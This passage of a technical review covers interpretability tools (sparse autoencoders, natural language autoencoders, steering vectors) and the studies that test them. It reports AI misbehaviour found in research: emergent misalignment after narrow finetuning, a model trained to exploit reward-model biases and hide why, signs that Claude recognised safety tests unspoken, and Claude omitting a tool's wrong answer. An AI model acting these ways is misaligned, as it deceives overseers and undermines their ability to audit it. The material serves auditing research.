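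The team used 4,046 messages for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. Some harmful requests came with extra text meant to get past the model's safety training. Some harmless messages contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used tricks and innocent tasks that did not appear in training.

The team scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar messages. Probes on a single latent did much worse and did not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new messages of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar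 messages, where the team had expected them to outperform it.

One possible reason was that Gemma Scope's training data contained no replies written by the chat model. Finetuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of message, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the finetuned dictionary). The reconstructions had lost information that helps a probe detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of message.

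Smith and colleagues weren't sure why the sparse probes fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case the probes would have had trouble detecting it even with a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may also lack the right latents or represent them imprecisely. Or it may represent the accidental differences as neatly as the important ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't make it more likely to use the important ones.

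The team decided to deprioritize fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, based partly on known faults such as absorption and on other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The researchers speculated that the field had over-invested in the technique, but they expected it to remain useful for exploring unexplained failures. They also admitted that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

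Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the experiment didn't really test sparse autoencoders, because even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that its failure was evidence about interpretability in general more than about sparse autoencoders. Marks would have preferred a test in which a person reads the labels and decides which latents the classifier may use.

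Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against dictionaries if they can't do it and linear probes can. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse results from the dictionary, but took the large gap as a sign that it had not captured the right concepts.

Marks's objection seems right for the probes on a few latents, but it doesn't cover the probes on reconstructions, which could use everything the dictionary had kept. Those probes did worse than the ones on the original activations because the dictionary had lost information, and that loss is a fault of sparse autoencoders in particular.

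### More than a hundred other tasks

The result for harmful intent might not hold for other concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, names of basketball players and happy tweets. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

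In practice, a researcher can try several methods and keep whichever works best. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated two researchers, one with five standard methods, including logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe), and one with the same five plus probes on sparse autoencoder latents. For each task, each researcher chose the method with the best validation score and applied it to fresh test data. If the latents add anything useful, the second researcher should do better on average.

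With plenty of balanced data, the researcher with access to latents chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour sparse autoencoders, cutting the training set to as few as two examples or making one class as rare as 5%. Access to latents still gave no meaningful improvement on average.

They also tested probes after flipping up to half of the training labels at random and, separately, on data that differed from the training data, for example in another language. Validation scores would have been misleading in these tests, so they compared a probe on latents directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

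One of these tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A latent whose label mentioned living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages, but researchers can't assume that every latent with a sensible label will.

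An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the value at the last token. When they switched to the highest value, probes on latents won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but the baseline still used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

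Kantamneni and colleagues don't judge sparse autoencoders as a whole by their results. They suspect that even a list of a model's true features might help a probe only a little, which is close to Marks's objection. Still, it is fairly clear that someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should train a linear probe first.

### Finding faults in a dataset

Smith and colleagues had more success using latents to check their training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless messages seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a message was harmless.

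They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. This biased the comparison slightly against the dictionary, because the linear probes benefited from data that had been cleaned partly by using the dictionary.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in published datasets. In one, the task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A latent that fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences.

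Ordinary probes could find these faults too. Logistic regression picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran the probe for machine-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. So a dictionary isn't necessary here, but it can be convenient because its labels already exist. It also breaks the difference between two groups into several parts, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix them.

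Removing a misleading cue is harder than finding it. Marks and colleagues had earlier used latents to correct a classifier trained on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled by profession. The classifier relied on gender, so they found the latents related to gender and stopped the classifier from using them. Marks thinks the impressive part is that they needed no labelled data separating gender from profession.

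Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. The argument for the method still applies to cues that deleting words can't remove. For instance, it could be very hard to collect examples that show whether a model tends to give the right answer or the answer people believe is right. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, since researchers could instead put the effort into creating the missing data.

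### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute these mixed results to whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders do badly in tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or steer towards it, as in the probing studies and AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler methods beat latents at both. They do well in tasks where the researcher is still looking for the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

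In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues built a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

They tested the method on synthetic datasets with known correct hypotheses. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the correct hypotheses and adds fewer wrong ones. The dictionary beat the other methods by at least 0.06. On real data, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

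Unreliable latents do less damage when researchers use them only to find hypotheses. Suppose a latent for surprise misses a third of the surprising headlines. A detector built on it would miss them too. But a researcher can read the latent's label, have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise, and test the connection with clicks without using the latent again. Gaps due to absorption would weaken the original signal, but they wouldn't affect that test.

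Researchers have applied the same approach to data about language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study that looked for features of answers that predict which ones people prefer. In human ratings used to train chat models, the study found that raters favoured toxic answers and disliked answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* similarly argues for using dictionaries to compare models' outputs, because they supply many possible differences to examine. However, these studies use a dictionary to learn about texts, so they don't need its latents to be units of the model that wrote the texts.

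The division between known and unknown concepts leaves out cases where people know what to look for but can't collect the examples that a probe would need. In the biographies, for example, the researchers knew that gender was the problem but had no data that isolated it. Marks sees more value in such cases than in discovering problems nobody anticipated, which Marks estimates accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability.

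### A persona behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to explain emergent misalignment. This failure occurs when finetuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour unintentionally makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

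To find out what had changed, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after finetuning and calculated how much each latent's average value had risen. This gave them 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

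The most influential of the ten was the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misaligned, and steering finetuned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour. The latent was active in every misaligned model examined, in some cases before tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment.

This is probably the best example of what a dictionary can add. The finetuning data was about subjects such as cars, health or computer code, so there was no obvious reason to look for a persona. Subtracting the average activations before finetuning from those after it would have given the researchers one vector combining everything that had changed, whereas the dictionary split the change into parts they could label and test separately. Still, they already knew about the misbehaviour and used it to choose the ten latents, so they discovered a likely cause of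 a known problem rather than the problem itself.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of comparison on four open-weight models. Finetuning again strengthened latents related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened latents related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single latent raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in models that had been behaving well. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the latents' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

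### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a way to practise auditing. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it.

A later version of the game used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An auditor wins by discovering that the model's odd habits all exploit biases it has learned about.

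Dictionaries helped AI auditors in an earlier experiment, but only when the dictionary's training data included the invented documents. This suggests the dictionary may have been a complicated way of searching that data. Marks notes that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline in the original game. A search engine is much easier to set up than a dictionary, so dictionaries need to be compared with simple methods for discovery as well as for detection.

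### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like sparse autoencoders, their method reconstructs activations, but it uses English text instead of a list of latents. They turn each activation into a few short paragraphs and then try to recover the activation from the text.

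A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an activation. Training tries to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor.

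The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they get a high reward. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 for one description of an activation and 0.5 for another, the first gets the higher reward, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like it. The two models improve together, and nobody has to label what the activation represents.

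This training doesn't work from a cold start, because a model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model might be thinking about at the end of many text fragments, and first trained both parts on these summaries. After this first step, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

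The two models could have developed a private code, since the loss doesn't require the text to mean anything. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model replied in Russian, and before the message contained any obvious reason to. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this.

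Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The percentages depend on how many tokens are checked, so they are better for comparing tests than for estimating what the model believes.

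In the auditing game, the researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor, an AI agent, could talk to the model and use tools. Without access to the model's training data, it found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an NLA, and in less than 3% when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's other habits.

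The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under audit and its weights therefore contain knowledge of the fictional study. The verbalizer might add information from its weights that isn't in the activation. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the output depends partly on the activation. The source of the information may not matter much to an auditor who only needs a lead.

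A success rate of 12–15% is still low. When agents could search only the text from the model's first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further benefit. NLAs are most useful when the auditor can't see the relevant data or doesn't know where to search.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

NLAs often invent details. While Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. They could test only claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check.

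Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can do that too. For example, "the man drinking champagne" can identify someone at a party even if his glass contains cider.

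Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence for this worry. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All the test scores rose at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and what methods were used to solve maths problems.

Bazzani and Mossing did find that Qwen was usually better at judging a writer's age or native language, or a book's period, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information that it couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at judging these things from the text, which leaves less for an NLA to add. They also cite a study in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to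 the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

Changes to training can reduce the number of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Training with this reward for longer made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer to narrow down the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of aiming at a single one. This kept the descriptions useful while limiting the growth of false claims.

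Another limitation of NLAs is the compute they need. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need only simple calculations, so they are better suited to continuous monitoring.

Sparse autoencoders can also help to check an NLA's descriptions. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. To test this, the researchers traced how sparse features influenced the reply, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude was reading the question.

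## How is a steering vector made and applied?

In its usual form, steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly $v$ steers the model and whether it steers towards the concept or away from it. The least demanding way to find $v$ uses two short prompts, and the most demanding trains $v$ on examples of the wanted output.

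### One pair of prompts, or hundreds

To make a model more affectionate, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran it on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations entering layer $\ell$, and subtracted one from the other:

$$v = h^{(\ell)}(\text{Love}) - h^{(\ell)}(\text{Hate})$$

If the two prompts differ in token count, the method pads the shorter one. It then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, which gives one vector per token, and adds these vectors to the activations for the user's prompt, starting at a chosen position. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. The method needs no optimisation, so trying a new vector takes almost no time.

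Subtracting a single pair of prompts captures more than the intended concept, because "Love" and "Hate" also have different spellings and tend to appear in different phrases. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The first prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, such as accepting the change, and the second ends with the other letter. For $n$ pairs, with activations from the position of the letter, the vector is

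$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The two members of each pair also differ in their final letter, A or B. If the wanted answer is A for half of the questions, this difference cancels out in the average.

The average difference is the vector $v$ that minimises $\sum_i \|(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}) - v\|^2$. In that sense it is the best single shift for turning activations without the behaviour into activations with it. The calculation does not measure what the model does after the shift. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

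The examples don't have to come in pairs, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 72 responses that contained a concept and 72 unrelated ones that didn't. Matched pairs still help, since they keep everything except the concept as similar as possible.

### The first principal component

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also start from differences between activations, but look for the direction along which the differences vary most. They put each text into a template that asks about the amount of some concept in it, such as honesty, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair up the texts and calculate a difference $\delta_i$ for each pair. The first principal component of these differences is

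$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \left(v \cdot (\delta_i - \bar{\delta})\right)^2$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average difference. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough, and they don't need labels. In random pairs, the more honest text sometimes comes first and sometimes second, so the differences spread out in both directions along the honesty axis.

With sorted pairs, the method can miss the concept entirely. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0) and two pairs give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which contain only noise. Reversing the second pair gives (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5). Their average is (0, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the first principal component is the concept's direction. This is why Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference when they know which member of each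 pair shows the behaviour.

A principal component has no preferred sign, so researchers still need a few labelled examples to find out which direction corresponds to honesty. They also have to check that the component represents honesty at all. If the texts vary more in length than in honesty, the first component may well represent length instead.

### A probe's weights

Another candidate for $v$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes alongside the difference of means. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy

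$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i \log \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b) + (1 - y_i)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a probability. This rewards the probe for separating the two groups, which can favour a poor direction for steering.

Suppose each activation has two entries and the concept is "positive review". Positive reviews score 1 higher than negative ones on the first entry, on average, and the same on the second, so the concept's shift is $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because longer reviews raise both. If both groups have this same bell-shaped spread, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a group:

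$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The second entry does not predict sentiment by itself, but it indicates how much of the first entry is due to length. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry from the first keeps the difference between the groups at 1 and cuts the variance within each group from 1 to 0.19. The probe therefore ranks a random positive review above a random negative one about 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the first entry alone.

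Steering along the probe, (1, −0.9), lowers the second entry by 0.9 for every 1 that it raises the first. If the second entry represents length, the model will write shorter as well as more positive reviews. This steering also produces unusual activations, because the two entries normally rise and fall together. The shift for the concept itself, (1, 0), doesn't change the second entry. Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix gives (0.19, 0), which recovers the direction of that shift. An autoencoder's latents have separate encoder and decoder vectors for a similar reason.

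Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions that runs from the probe to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

In the example above, this direction is (1, −0.9/(1+λ)), so a larger $\lambda$ brings it closer to (1, 0). For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance per dimension, which is 1 in the example. The AUC was 0.96–0.98 at that setting, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best at a larger $\lambda$, between 10 and 316 times the average variance. In a sweep over ten depths, this order held for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

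For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27–56% better than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. The covariance argument doesn't guarantee that the difference of means will steer best, because steering also depends on how later layers respond to each part of the added vector.

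Real probes may steer worse than the ideal one because researchers have to estimate thousands of weights from limited data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained by ordinary least squares, without a penalty on large weights, put much of their weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Changing the activation along those directions didn't reliably change the output.

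Many different directions can detect the same thing. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each separated fake examples from real ones almost perfectly, yet their cosine similarity was 0.11. Their similarities to the direction for intervening on the model were 0.12 and −0.06. The second detector was a difference of means, so calculating a direction that way doesn't ensure that it matches the one needed for control.

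Detectors and shifts also transfer differently between models. If a matrix $M$ approximately converts model A's activations into model B's, and $N$ converts them back, then a shift $v$ in A becomes $Mv$ in B. A probe $w$ becomes $N^\top w$, because the score $w \cdot h_A$ is roughly $w \cdot N h_B$. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probes, and that transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Part of that loss may come from errors in the matrices.

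### Vectors trained on the model's output

Researchers can also choose a vector directly for its effect on the output. They start with some vector, measure how likely the steered model is to produce the wanted text, and use gradient descent to improve the vector while the model's weights stay frozen. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the supervised steering vector in *AxBench* maximises

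$$\sum_t \log P\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h \leftarrow h + v\right)$$

This is the usual finetuning objective, except that only the entries of $v$ are trained. It does not require the vector to detect the concept.

Wu, Arora and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to do both. It has a single vector $w$ of length one, which gives each token the reading $\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. During training, the average of the $k$ largest readings in the text sets the strength of the push at every token:

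$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \text{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

If the readings are 4, 2, 1 and 0 and $k$ is 2, $3w$ is added at every token. Training again maximises the probability of the wanted text, with an L1 penalty on the readings outside the top $k$, here 1 and 0. The wanted text becomes likely only if $w$ gives high readings where the concept is present and also moves the output towards the concept. After training, the user sets the coefficient by hand, as with any other steering vector.

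These two methods train only on wanted responses. Preference training uses pairs: a response $y^c$ that contains the concept and an ordinary response $y$ to the same prompt. An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), compares how much steering changes the probability of each:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_v(y^c \mid x)}{P(y^c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_v(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

where $P_v$ is the steered model and $P$ the original. Training raises $\Delta$ when the coefficient is positive and lowers it when the coefficient is negative, so that one vector can both add and suppress the concept.

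Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that the comparison with the original model keeps the vector too cautious. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely without steering, and a method that stays near the original probabilities will struggle to produce one. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares the two responses under the steered model alone:

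$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log P_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log P_v(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops the loss from penalising responses for being long. The weight $\beta$ is larger when $y^c$ is much less likely than $y$ under the original model. A second comparison, $\Delta^{-}$, rewards the ordinary response when the vector's direction has been removed from the activation. The training loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

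Wu, Yu and colleagues also vary the coefficient at random during training. If a vector is trained at only one strength, its effect may not scale smoothly to others. They found that varying the coefficient also made training considerably more stable.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The choice of layer matters because early layers may not have computed the concept yet, and after a late layer little of the network remains to act on the change. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. They then tried steering at every layer. The effects were largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

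Most other studies also steer near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker use a layer about 44% of the way up, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 of a large model so that half the network can still respond to the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a layer about two-thirds of the way up. But Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked at the first layer of GPT-2-XL and was most effective at layer 6 of 48. A topic that a single word can introduce may need less computation than a behaviour such as refusal.

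A steering vector can be taken from one token position and added at another, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols. Panickssery and colleagues take the vector from the answer letter and add it at every token after the user's prompt. *Steering Awareness* adds it only at the last token of the prompt, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it at every token. Adding the vector at a single token can still affect the rest of the response, because attention layers carry information from that token to later ones.

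Some researchers calculate a candidate vector for each layer and token position, then pick one. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they may choose the one with the strongest or clearest effect on the output, or use a statistical measure such as the similarity between candidates.

The coefficient is hard to compare across studies because its meaning depends on the length of the vector. *Steering Awareness* keeps the difference of means at its original length, so a coefficient of 1 adds one average difference. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales the vector to length one, so the coefficient is the distance moved. Sadeghi and Becker make the push proportional to the length of the activation:

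$$h \leftarrow h + a\,\|h\|\,w$$

With $a = 0.1$, an activation of length 200 moves by 20. Scaling by activation length still doesn't make models fully comparable. The reference strength was 0.1 for Llama and Qwen but 0.01 for Gemma, whose activations at the chosen layer are far longer.

Researchers try several coefficients, because one that is too small has no visible effect and one that is too large damages the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues multiply the largest reading recorded for a concept by each of 14 factors, choose the factor that works best on five instructions, and test it on five others.

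To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjust the coefficients until each direction has the same side effect, which they measure as the average change in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences:

$$K = \text{average of } \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{steered}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without adjusting for KL, a direction could seem better just because it disturbs the model more. Random vectors of the same length are another useful control, since adding any vector would cause some changes in the output.

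### Removing a direction

Subtracting a fixed vector reduces a concept by the same amount everywhere, even where it is already absent. Projection instead removes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The activation (3, 1) from the start of this report has a reading of 2.6 along the arrow for formal writing, (0.6, 0.8). Projection subtracts 2.6 times the arrow, or (1.56, 2.08). This leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero. Projection requires no choice of coefficient, but it assumes that a reading of zero means the concept is absent.

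Some variants treat positive and negative readings differently. RePS removes the direction only if the reading is positive. Zou and colleagues also describe an operation that adds $v$ when the reading is positive and subtracts it when the reading is negative, which amplifies the existing tendency. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes projecting out the direction and then adding $v$ back, which gives every activation the same reading.

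### Clamping is steering with a variable coefficient

Clamping a latent sets its value instead of adding a constant. The calculation involves the whole autoencoder, but most of the terms cancel, which makes clamping similar to adding a steering vector.

Write $z_f$ for the current value of latent $f$ and $d_f$ for its decoder direction. Clamping the latent to the value $a$ changes one term of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

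$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} - z_f d_f + a\, d_f$$

Adding back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{new}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (a - z_f)\, d_f$$

Clamping is therefore steering along the latent's decoder direction with the coefficient $a - z_f$. The encoder is needed only to compute $z_f$. If $a$ is 10, the coefficient is 10 on a token where the latent is off, 3 where its value is 7, and −2 where its value is 12. Latents are off on most tokens, so clamping to a high value usually has the same effect as adding $a\,d_f$. Wu, Arora and colleagues add the decoder direction instead of clamping when they test latents.

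Clamping a latent to zero removes only that latent's contribution, while projection removes everything along its decoder direction. Suppose latent $f$ has the value 3, another latent has the value 2, and their decoder directions have length one and a dot product of 0.5. If nothing else contributes, the activation's component along $d_f$, the decoder direction of $f$, is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Clamping $f$ to zero subtracts 3 and leaves the 1 from the other latent, whereas projection subtracts all 4. Clamping is more selective if the autoencoder has separated the two concepts correctly, but if the other latent has absorbed part of the concept, clamping leaves that part behind.

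The best value of $a$ also varies between latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and chose one for each latent. Wu, Arora and colleagues scaled each latent's coefficient by that latent's highest known value.

### Why adding a fixed vector works

The simplest explanation for why steering works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If so, adding a concept's direction changes the activations in the same way the model does when it represents that concept. The difference of means should approximate this direction because differences unrelated to the concept tend to average out.

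Hewitt offers a counterexample to the additive part of this account, in which two vectors each steer for their own task but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, and one could object that a difference of means is more natural. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural". The counterexample shows that vectors can steer successfully without adding in an orderly way, though the vectors for many ordinary concepts may still do so.

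Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain steering through the probabilities of individual tokens. They analyse a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and calculates each token's score as a linear function of the activation. The score of token $z$ after context $c$ is then $\log p(z \mid c)$ plus a constant. Adding a difference of means changes the score by $\alpha M(z)$, where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. The new probabilities are

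$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

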